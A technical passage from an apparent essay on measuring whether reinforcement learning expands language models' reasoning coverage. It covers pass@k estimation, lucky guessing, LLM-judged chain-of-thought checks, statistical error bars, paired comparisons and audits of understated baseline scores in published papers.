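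Guessing can also succeed less often than the formula gives. If a model makes the same mistake every time and gets 240 when the answer is 120, more tries do not help. Qwen2.5-32B never reached the right answer to seven of the 30 AIME 2025 problems in 1,024 tries at each, although a uniform guesser would have had a 64 percent chance on each.

Luck probably helps base models more than RL-tuned ones at large k. A model whose wrong answers vary more makes more distinct guesses in the same number of tries, whereas an RL-tuned model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, as Yang found with ProRL.

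### Reading the reasoning by hand

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning on GSM8K problems that each model had answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5 percent of tries. The base model had 25 such problems and wrote at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The RL-tuned model also had 25, with a correct chain for 23. On mathematics problems with images, each model had a correct chain for 7 of 8.

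For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked guessable. They repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-7B for an answer without any working, and dropped problems it got right at least once but less than 5 percent of the time. They kept problems it got right more often, because those were probably easy. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves kept much the same shape. Among the rarely solved problems, the base model had a correct chain of reasoning for 5 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case with skipped steps, and the RL-tuned model had one for 4 of 6.

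The GSM8K result makes it unlikely that the base model's coverage on that benchmark is mostly luck. The AIME sample is too small to support the same conclusion, since 5 out of 6 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to almost 100 percent.

One correct chain per problem is a sensible standard for coverage, but it is little help in judging how far to trust any one correct answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* describes a harsher check on right answers that appeared in only one response and were not the model's most common answer. About 16 percent came from a clearly wrong method, and the researchers put the overall share of false positives at roughly 30 percent. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also read solutions by hand, from instruction-tuned models. They found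 flawed reasoning behind right answers more often on harder tests, and more often when they counted any right answer among the samples than when a reward model picked one response.

### CoT-Pass@K

Reading every correct response in a large comparison would take too long, so Wen and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the pass@k formula but counts a response as a success only if its final answer is right and the judge finds its chain of thought (CoT), or written working, sound.

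Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, its RL-tuned version. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, checked each solution three times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the RL-tuned model led at every k up to 1,024. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, RL made less difference because the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning if given enough tries. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement. They attributed this to Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers, since DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

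They repeated the AIME check with a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and published its counts for every problem. This table adds them up, taking the majority of three verdicts on each response. It shows how many of the 30 problems each model solved in 1,024 tries:

| Requirement | AIME 2024, base | AIME 2024, RL-tuned | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, RL-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
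| At least one right answer with sound reasoning | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| At least five right answers with sound reasoning | 11 | 20 | 8 | 17 |

The two models solved nearly the same number of problems when only final answers were checked. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the RL-tuned model solved 8 more problems than the base model on AIME 2024 and 14 more on AIME 2025, including every problem the base model solved. On one AIME 2025 problem, the base model gave 160 correct answers and the RL-tuned model gave 154. The judge accepted 136 of the RL-tuned model's solutions and none of the base model's.

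These counts weaken the claim that RL only makes existing solutions more frequent. On another AIME 2025 problem, the number of sound solutions rose from 0 to 978. By the rule of three, the base model could still solve that problem soundly up to about 0.3 percent of the time, but an increase from 0.3 to 96 percent would still be large.

They also look less favourable to the base model than the hand checks did. Qwen2.5-32B solved 17 AIME 2024 problems in fewer than 5 percent of tries, and the judge found a sound solution to only 7 of them, compared with 5 of 6 in the sample that Yue and colleagues read. The two results may be compatible, because Yue and colleagues had already filtered out the problems that looked easiest to guess and were reading a smaller model's work. The RL-tuned model had only 5 such rare successes, and they were no more trustworthy, with a sound solution for 2 of them.

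### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

DAPO's training program never checked the reasoning, so it is not obvious why the reasoning improved. Wen and colleagues offer a simple argument. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and c the share of responses with sound reasoning. The average reward in a large group is

μ = c × α + (1 − c) × β

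If α is greater than β, sound responses score above the group's mean on average, and unsound ones score below it. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the group's mean is 0.26. Sound responses average 0.64 above it and unsound ones 0.16 below, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely.

The argument concerns averages, so training can also make a faulty shortcut more common if it usually gives the right number. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model came to answer many of the training problems correctly almost every time. Even then, for the median problem, only about 70 percent of the right answers had sound reasoning. Training could not improve this further, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and there are none when every answer is right.

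Mang and colleagues found the same weakness in their RL-tuned Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2024, it produced a sound solution within 1,024 tries for only 26.7 percent of problems, about 31 points below its score when only final answers were checked. When they rewarded the model for its reasoning, graded against a rubric for each problem, instead of its final answers, the figure rose to 62.6 percent.

### How far the result depends on the judge

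The RL-tuned model scored higher than the base model on AIME with all three judges that Wen and colleagues tried, the 8-billion-parameter one and two sizes of gpt-oss. But the judges did not always accept the same solutions. On AIME 2025, the verdicts of the smallest and largest judges had a correlation of 0.76 for the base model's solutions and 0.66 for the RL-tuned model's, whose errors were harder to spot.

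A lenient judge favours the model with more right answers. On one AIME 2024 problem, the RL-tuned model gave the right answer 483 times, and the judge accepted only one of those solutions. A judge that wrongly passed one flawed solution in 100 would have accepted about five of them. The last row of the table therefore requires five sound solutions, and the RL-tuned model still leads by nine problems on each test.

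A strict judge puts the model with fewer right answers at a disadvantage. On 14 AIME 2025 problems, the base model had a right answer but no accepted solution, and on six of those it had been right only once. A uniform guesser would also average one right answer per problem, but if any of those six solutions was valid, the base model lost credit for that problem through a single mistaken rejection.

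The judge's instructions to look for missing steps and incomplete justification may also have favoured the RL-tuned model's style, because base models write less. On DAPO's training problems, the median sound solution was 862 tokens long for the base model and 2,266 for the RL-tuned one. On one MATH-500 problem, the base model had to find the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). It tried x = 1 and y = −1, got 1/4, and gave that as the maximum, which is correct. The judge rejected the solution for not ruling out other points. That is fair by the standards of a proof, but it means CoT-Pass@K treats trying a sensible point the same as guessing blindly.

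All three judges received the same instructions, so their agreement cannot rule out this bias. Wen and colleagues read many of the rejected solutions and agreed with the judge, though blind human ratings of both models would be stronger evidence. Newer judges can do this reasonably well. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts with those of human experts and got an F1 score of 0.90, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues had found GPT-4o unsatisfactory at the same task.

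The choice of starting model and prompt seems to matter more than the choice of judge. Wen and colleagues compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, its RL-tuned version, and found no clear gap on AIME at large k, even with the reasoning check. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, used RL to train Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction-tuned model, with its thinking mode switched off. Given 192 tries at each of 50 hard problems, the starting model found sound solutions to 10 percent of them in that mode, while the RL-tuned versions found sound solutions to between 46 and 60 percent. With thinking switched on, the starting model reached 50 percent. A prompt that suppresses the starting model's reasoning can therefore give the RL-tuned model a lead in CoT-Pass@K, just as it can in pass@1.

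### Requiring repeated success

Another way to discount luck is to ignore problems that a model solves only occasionally, which needs no judge. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems on which the success rate is at least τ:

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p_i ≥ τ) / N

Pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

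At k = 1, every success-rate threshold has the same weight. At k = 256, thresholds below about 0.012 carry 95 percent of the weight, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether success rates exceed about 1 percent. At rates that low, a lucky guess can count as much toward the score as a real solution.

The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model has a success rate of 0.6 on four of them and 0.03 on the other six. The RL-tuned model has a success rate of 0.9 on three, 0.4 on three and 0 on four.

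| Threshold τ | Base model | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.2 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.8 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The lead changes three times, so an evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the results can favour either model. It is safer to fix the threshold in advance or publish the whole curve.

In the experiments by Dragoi and colleagues, the base model outperformed the RL-tuned models only at very low thresholds. On a harder version of the OMEGA probability task, which differed from the training problems, it was well ahead of them at large k and at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage had fallen sharply once the threshold reached 0.025. Across five OMEGA tasks, it solved 14.9 percent of problems at a threshold of 0.2 and 1.1 percent at 0.8, while a GRPO-trained version solved 22.7 and 12.0 percent at the same thresholds.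 The ranking of the RL methods also depended on the threshold. On an integration task, GRPO led KL-Cov, a method designed to preserve entropy, by 66.0 to 62.0 percent at the lower threshold but trailed it by 48.7 to 56.3 percent at the higher one.

*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) introduced a related measure, G-Pass@k, which is the chance that at least a fraction τ of k responses are correct. For one problem with success rate p, it is

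G-Pass@k = Σ_j C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j), for j from τk (rounded up) to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j responses out of k. When τ is close to 0, one success is enough and the measure equals pass@k. When τ is 1, every response must be right. A guesser choosing among 30 answers has a 42 percent chance of at least one success in 16 tries, but only about a 0.2 percent chance of four or more.

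In the paper's results, the ranking of two instruction-tuned models reversed when more responses had to be correct. With 16 responses per problem, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 33.3 percent and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 13.6 percent when one correct response was enough. When 12 had to be correct, Qwen scored 0.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The greedy scores in the same comparison all differ by multiples of about 6.7 points, which suggests that the test had 15 problems, so Llama's lead probably comes from a single problem that it solves reliably.

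These measures test reliability, but a model can reliably reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. DAPO-32B answered the last problem of the first AIME 2024 paper correctly in 1,010 of 1,024 tries, which would pass a threshold of 0.8 or even 0.95, but gpt-oss-120b found sound reasoning in only 48 of them. Thresholds also exclude valid solutions that a model rarely finds. Yue and colleagues' claim concerns these rare solutions, so results at a high threshold cannot refute it.

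### Why code is harder to guess

A program must give the right output for every test input to pass, so a guess would have to be lucky many times in one response. If a wrong program had an independent 0.5 chance of passing each of 20 tests, it would pass them all about once in a million tries. Yue et al. and Wen et al. therefore both treat pass@k as reliable for code. Guessing is also unlikely to explain AceReason-Nemotron's lead at 1,024 tries.

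Real tests are not independent, and they cover only some inputs. Suppose the task is to recognise prime numbers and the tests use 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. A program that only checks whether the input is 2, 3, 5 or 7 passes them all but fails on 11. If one wrong program in 1,000 passes the tests like this, then 1,024 tries at a problem the model cannot solve have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false success, the same as for uniform guessing on AIME.

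Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues in their work on false positives, found that with flawed checkers the true accuracy of the accepted programs can fall as the number of samples grows. More sampling can therefore leave a user who relies on the tests worse off. An evaluator who has kept the programs can run the accepted ones on additional tests, which is easier than judging a mathematical argument.

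## How many samples and problems a comparison needs

Even when grading is sound, every score is based on a limited number of responses to a limited set of problems. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few lucky or unlucky samples can determine whether two pass@k curves cross.

### Estimating pass@k from n samples

The simplest way to measure pass@64 is to draw 64 responses to each problem and check whether any is correct. The result is right on average but noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore drew more responses than they needed (200 per problem, for k up to 100) and used all of them. If c of the n responses are correct, their estimate for the problem is

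1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices in which every response is wrong. Their ratio is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n, without repeats, all fail. Any k independent responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The ratio averages over all sets of k responses, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, and the estimate is unbiased whenever n is at least k. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) classifies the estimate as a U-statistic, a type of average that has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate from the same data.

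A tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose p is 0.5 and an evaluator draws two responses to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75:

| Correct responses | Probability | Shortcut | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The shortcut of putting the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average for every k above 1, because the formula is concave in p. If one of two responses is correct, for example, the shortcut for pass@2 allows for picking the wrong one twice, although the two actual tries included a success. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even when the number of samples was more than five times k. A model can therefore appear to improve just because the evaluator sampled it more often.

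The bias is large on problems that a model rarely solves. If p is 1/256 and the evaluator draws 256 responses, the true pass@256 is 63 percent, but the shortcut gives 47 percent on average. A base model's lead at large k usually comes from such problems, so the shortcut can hide a crossover.

### Why the right end of the curve is noisy

When k equals n, the unbiased estimate of pass@k for a problem is 1 if any response is correct and 0 otherwise. A problem the model solved once in 256 tries counts the same as one it solved every time. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the right end of their curves, where the base models lead, has the most sampling noise.

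Drawing more than k samples per problem lets the estimate change in smaller steps. With 512 responses, one success gives an estimated pass@256 of 0.5, and two give 0.75. The table shows the largest standard error, in points, that sampling alone can cause at large k. This error occurs when every problem has the success rate that makes its estimate most uncertain.

| Samples per problem | 30 problems | 500 problems |
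|---|---|---|
| n = k | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| n = 2k | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| n = 4k | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Actual noise is lower than the worst-case bound, because models solve many of the problems either every time or never. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) uses such bounds to recommend between 2k and 4k samples for estimating pass@k, and *QuestA* (2025) uses at least 2k. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 responses per problem from their base and RL-tuned models to estimate pass@256. They drew only 256 from the method that combines the two models, so its score of 67.5 percent is simply the share of problems it solved at least once, 81 out of 120.

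### Noise from samples, problems and training runs

More samples reduce only one kind of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test problems as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible problems. For pass@1 with N problems and n samples each, the squared standard error is then

SE² = (1/N) × [ Var(p_i) + (1/n) × mean of p_i(1 − p_i) ]

Var(p_i) measures how much the success rate varies between problems, and it does not depend on how many samples the evaluator draws. The other term is sampling noise, which shrinks as n grows.

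For a model with 75 percent accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error with one sample per problem is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 points. The choice of problems can contribute at most this much, and does so only if the model solves each problem either every time or never. In an example by Miller, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, taking two samples per problem instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds.

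Treating every response as a separate observation makes the standard error too small. With 64 samples on each of 500 problems, it would be 0.24 points, as if the test had 32,000 different problems. Greedy decoding removes the sampling term, but it can also turn intermediate success rates into zeros and ones, which increases Var(p_i). In the even-spread example, Var(p_i) triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

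An error estimate needs to include the choice of problems when a claim extends beyond the problems tested. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that an evaluator who cares only about one specific set of questions can ignore that choice. For example, a claim that RL narrows coverage of competition mathematics requires the broader error estimate, while testing whether RL made a model lose the ability to solve a particular AIME problem requires only enough samples on that problem.

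Researchers need to repeat the training to measure how much the result would change between runs, because adding samples or problems can't measure this. Yin and colleagues trained one of their RL recipes twice with different random seeds, and the two models scored 80.6 and 78.6 percent on MATH-500. Their eight RL recipes ranged from 77.6 to 81.0 percent, so much of the difference between recipes could come from the seed. The base model scored 71.6 percent, and a two-point difference between seeds is too small to explain the gap between it and the RL models.

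The same caution applies to the decline in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found during GRPO training. They measured three checkpoints of one run, so their result doesn't show how much the decline would vary between runs. They also tested every checkpoint on the same problems, and Wang points out that even a smooth training curve of this kind can't show the noise from the choice of problems.

### Comparing both models on the same problems

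Problems that are hard for a base model are usually hard for its RL-tuned version too. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models on each problem and then averages the differences. Its variance is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more the models agree about which problems are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise. Wang estimates how large a difference in pass@1 must be to reach the usual 5 percent significance level on HumanEval's 164 problems, for typical models with about 50 percent accuracy:

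| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many samples | 8 points |
| Paired, one sample per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many samples | 2 to 4 points |

When k equals n, each model has either solved a problem or not, and a sign test uses only the problems that exactly one model solved. If neither model had wider coverage, each of these problems would be equally likely to have been solved by either model.

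In the GRPO experiment on MATH-500, pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent after 150 steps, a difference of five problems (481 against 486). The published totals do not show how many problems the RL-tuned model gained and how many it lost. If it gained five and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance 6 percent of the time. If it gained 19 and lost 14, the most the totals allow, the chance would be 49 percent. No possible split is significant at the 5 percent level.

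On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues found four problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved and its RL-tuned version did not, and none that only the RL-tuned version solved. This gives the base model a 13-point lead, but if each of the four problems were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one 12.5 percent of the time.

In Yin and colleagues' results, a crossover depends on the choice of exam. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B-Base had a pass@32 of 36.7 percent (11 problems), compared with 30.0 percent (9 problems) for the version trained with RLVR on mathematics, a difference of two problems. Over the 90 problems from AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, the RL-tuned model led by 38.9 percent (35 problems) to 33.3 percent (30 problems).

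The pooled lead is not firm evidence either. The base model must have won at least two problems on AIME 2026, and the RL-tuned model at least seven on the other exams, so the most uneven split possible is seven to two. If each model were equally likely to win each of those nine problems, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would have an 18 percent chance.

A larger test can distinguish a small difference from chance. In Yang's comparison on 1,060 problems, the distilled model led ProRL by two percentage points. Of the 44 problems that only one of the two models solved, the distilled model solved 33, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 800 tests.

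### An interval around a crossover

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a different set of problems. It draws a new test of the same size from the existing problems, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result many times. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple average, where a formula works, but useful for complicated estimates. A crossover is one of these, because it depends on two whole curves. An evaluator can find an interval for it as follows:

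1. Draw at least 2k responses per problem from each model, where k is the largest value of interest, and count the correct ones.
2. For each problem and each k, calculate the unbiased pass@k estimate for both models and subtract the base model's from the RL-tuned model's.
3. Draw N problems at random with replacement, always keeping the two models' results on a problem together.
4. Average the differences at each k and record the first k at which the base model overtakes the RL-tuned one, or record that it never does.
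5. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the recorded values is the interval.

If more than 2.5 percent of the resamples have no crossover, the interval has no upper limit, and the evaluator can report only that any crossover lies above some k. The interval accounts for sampling noise and the choice of problems, because both affect the counts from step 1. It does not account for variation between training runs.

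The interval can be wide even if the evaluator knows every success rate exactly. In the invented 100-problem test, the base model overtakes the RL-tuned one at six tries. If the RL-tuned model's 60 good problems include all 50 of the base model's easier ones, resampling the problems would give an interval of roughly 4 to 8 tries.

A pass@k plot should have error bands on the comparison rather than on each curve, as Orly and colleagues' did, because bands around two separate curves can overlap even when the paired difference is clear. If the test combines several exams, the evaluator can resample within each exam, as Zhang and colleagues did with problem groups. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates paired intervals and accounts for repeated samples of the same problem.

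### Planning the number of problems

The sign test also gives a rough guide to how large a test should be. Let D be the share of problems that only one of the two models solves, and let Δ be the true difference in coverage. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level, the test needs about

N = 7.8 × (D − Δ²) / Δ²

| True difference | Problems only one model solves | Problems needed |
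|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 150 |
| 5 points | 10% | 310 |
| 2 points | 5% | 970 |
| 1 point | 3% | 2,300 |

Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 310 problems, or roughly ten years of AIME exams. With 512 samples per problem from each model, that comes to about 317,000 responses. For pass@1, an evaluator with a limited budget should usually add problems once each problem has a few samples. Pass@256 needs at least 256 samples on every problem, which limits how far the evaluator can reduce samples per problem to add more problems.

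### A Bayesian replacement for pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, propose dropping pass@k because its rankings are unstable. They start by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After c correct responses out of n, their estimate of the success rate on a problem is

m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

The model's score is the average of m over the N problems, and its variance is

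σ² = (1/N²) × Σ_i m_i(1 − m_i) / (n + 3)

When every model has the same number of samples, this score ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. Its practical advantage is a credible interval, a range that contains the true average with a stated probability under the statistical model's assumptions. Hariri and colleagues declare a winner only when the difference in scores is large enough relative to this uncertainty.

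In one study, researchers drew 80 samples per problem from 11 models and measured how many samples each evaluation method needed before its ranking of the models settled on the final one. On HMMT 2025, a student mathematics contest, the researchers' own method needed 44 samples on average, and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On AIME 2025, some rankings had still not settled after 80 samples. When the researchers ranked 20 models, the ranking failed to settle on any of the four contests for some orders of the samples.

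The intervals show which of these rankings to treat as ties. On AIME 2025, the 20 models fell into 11 ranks. In a simulation with 30 problems, two models had true averages of 60.8 and 62.1 percent. With 80 samples per problem, they were ranked correctly 84 percent of the time, and reaching about 95 percent took 199 samples per problem.

Those 199 samples establish which model scores higher on these 30 problems only. The variance formula has no term for the choice of problems, so the width of the interval shrinks towards zero as n grows. The 1.3-point difference is less than half of what one AIME problem adds to the score, and a different set of 30 could easily reverse it.

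Hariri and colleagues use the final ranking by average accuracy over all 80 samples as their reference, and that average is pass@1. The comparison therefore penalizes pass@k whenever it ranks models differently from pass@1, even if both rankings are correct. In the 100-problem test, no amount of sampling would make the two agree at k = 64. The proposed score is a good way to report pass@1 with its uncertainty, but it doesn't measure how many problems a model can solve within k tries.

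*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the variance of the pass@k estimator for a finite number of samples. Hariri and colleagues therefore overstate the case against pass@k when they say that its variance has no closed-form expression.

A Bayesian method can also estimate pass@k, but the prior assumption about success rates then matters much more. If the prior treats every success rate as equally likely, a model that fails a problem 128 times still has an estimated 89 percent chance of solving it within the next 1,024 tries, which is far too optimistic for hard problems. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, instead estimate the distribution of success rates from all the tasks together. This should help when samples are scarce, though predictions far beyond the number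 of samples still depend on the assumed shape of that distribution near zero.

Hariri and colleagues also suggest using a base model's results as the starting point for estimating its fine-tuned version's performance. That could save samples when ranking several fine-tuned models, but it is unsuitable for measuring the effect of RL because it would pull the RL-tuned model's estimate towards the base model's and make the gain look smaller.

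### What a ceiling does at large k

When a base model's coverage is near 100 percent, training can lower it much more than raise it. In the GRPO experiment on MATH-500, the base model left 19 problems unsolved, so no training method could have raised coverage by more than 3.8 points.

This can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose RL makes a model lose 2 percent of the problems that its base model solves and gain 25 percent of those that the base model misses. These are the expected results on two tests of 500 problems:

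| Base model solves | RL-tuned model loses | RL-tuned model gains | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 250 | 5 | 63 | +58 |

RL has the same effect in both rows, but it would appear to narrow coverage on the first test and greatly expand it on the second. To make the two tests comparable, a paper can report gains as a share of the problems the base model missed and losses as a share of those it solved.

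Pass@k curves also meet when both models approach 100 percent, whether or not RL taught the model anything. If both models solve every problem at least 5 percent of the time, both have a pass@256 of almost exactly 100 percent. The RL-tuned model's lead must then vanish, even if its success rate is higher on every problem. The few problems that remain unsolved may also be unusual, for example because the answer key is wrong or the grader cannot parse the notation.

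A test for new abilities should therefore leave the base model with many unsolved problems at the largest k, as Omni-MATH did. Selecting only the problems that the base model failed creates a different bias, because some of those failures were bad luck. To avoid this bias, an evaluator should draw fresh samples from both models after selecting the problems, or select hard problems using a third model's results.

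## Running, reporting and auditing a fair comparison

A narrow error bar does not correct a base model score that is 15 points too low. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a May 2025 online essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, examined seven widely shared RL papers and found that most reported baseline scores that were too low. In several cases, the RL-tuned model's published score was lower than a better measurement of the model it started from.

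### Low base scores in published papers

Chandak and colleagues compared the starting-model scores reported in seven papers with Qwen's official figures or the standardised ones from Hochlehnert and colleagues, without running any models. The seven papers included *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded responses at random, and the study by Wang, Yang and colleagues that trained on a single problem about wind on a sail.

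The table below gives the same kind of comparison for MATH-500, using the standardised base scores. The last row is Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, which was not among the seven. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| RL training | Starting model | Reported base | Re-measured base | Reported RL score | Reported gain | Gain over re-measured base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
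| Correctness reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Sail problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.4 | 28.4 | 15.1 |
| Sail problem | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 74.0 | 38.0 | 22.3 |
| Sail problem | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.0 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 9.0 | −4.9 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | 64.6 | 76.3 | 41.8 | 11.7 |

The last column subtracts a base score measured under one set of settings from an RL score measured under another, so it is not the true gain. Better settings might have raised the RL-tuned model's score too. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues allowed the distilled model 8,192 tokens per response, while the re-measurement allowed 32,768. With the larger limit, the RL-tuned version might also have scored above 84.9 percent.

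For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, indirect evidence suggests that better settings mainly help the base model. Versions trained with a correctness reward score between about 76 and 81 percent in almost every paper, whatever the settings. The base model's scores range from 49 to 69 percent, excluding the R1 template, which reduced its score to zero.

Qwen's official base scores also come from prompts with worked examples, which most RL papers leave out. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing RL results with these scores is not fully fair, but argue that a method credited with better reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few worked examples do. As with opening cues, this argument seems right for claims about reasoning but less convincing for claims about usefulness.

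The essay gives good reason to doubt the size of the published gains, but it does not show that RL achieved nothing. The model trained with a correctness reward still scores 14 points higher than the re-measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, and the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still gives the gains in the table. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports the critics on the base score. It reports that, without any training, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that format fixing accounts for a large part of the gain from RL on some single problems and on their full training set.

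Their paper has another problem that helps the RL side. They saved many checkpoints during training and reported the one with the best average over the six test sets, but the base model has only one checkpoint. The table uses their best checkpoint on MATH-500 alone.

### Re-running the models under common settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues did run the models. They first took nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and changed one setting at a time. These are the largest differences they found in pass@1:

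| What changed | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Random seed, AIME 2024 | 15 points between single runs |
| Random seed, AMC 2023 | 13 points between single runs |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster, AIME 2024 | 8 points |
| Evaluation program, AIME 2024 | 4.5 points |

Some of the cluster figure is probably noise between runs. An Open-RS model, one of those that varied most, had a standard deviation of about 6 points between single AIME runs. An average of ten runs would then have a standard error of 1.9 points, and the best and worst of five such averages would differ by more than 4 points by chance. The rest may come from small numerical differences between machines, which can change a token and then everything after it.

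Numerical precision can have a similar effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0 percent on MATH-500 as downloaded and 39.6 percent after their training program saved the same untrained weights in 32-bit format. An evaluator who compares the downloaded base model with a 32-bit RL checkpoint could mistake the 3.6-point difference for a gain from RL.

Instruction-tuned models did best with their own chat template and a mathematics prompt, and worse without a template. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore tuned the temperature and top-p for each model, used the template that suited it, and averaged results over ten runs for AIME and AMC and three runs for the larger tests.

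Under these conditions, most of the gains from RL on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model disappeared. Open-RS3 had a published AIME 2024 score of 46.7 percent but scored 29.7 percent in the re-run, compared with 28.7 percent for its starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues count only DeepScaleR as a robust improvement, with gains of 8.3 points on AIME 2024, 8.0 on AIME 2025 and 2.9 on MATH-500.

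That verdict is a little too strict for another model, FastCuRL, which gained 7.6, 4.7 and 3.0 points on the same tests. The paper plots the improvements against the spread of single runs, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2024 is hard to dismiss when compared with the noise in the averages.

RL that started from base models held up much better. On MATH-500, three RL-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12 to 15 points, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, an RL-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, gained 19. But on AIME 2025, the three Qwen2.5-Math-7B versions scored between 7.8 and 10.7 percent, compared with 8.7 for the base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the contrast with AIME 2024 as overfitting. Contamination is another possibility, because some of the 2024 problems seem to have been in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data.

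They also found no consistent loss of coverage with up to ten tries, but the tuned models' leads over their starting models tended to shrink as the number of tries grew. DeepScaleR led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one try and 0.2 with ten, and on AMC 2023 it went from 6.1 points ahead to 1.7 behind. Ten tries are too few to test the crossovers that Yue and colleagues reported at larger k.

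### When two audits disagree about the base model

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar audit with 32 samples per problem. The audit confirmed the result for Open-RS3, at 30.9 percent on AIME 2024. Its corrections lowered some published scores and raised others. The first version of ProRL, for example, scored 8.7 points below its published figure on Minerva and 6.4 points above it on AMC 2023.

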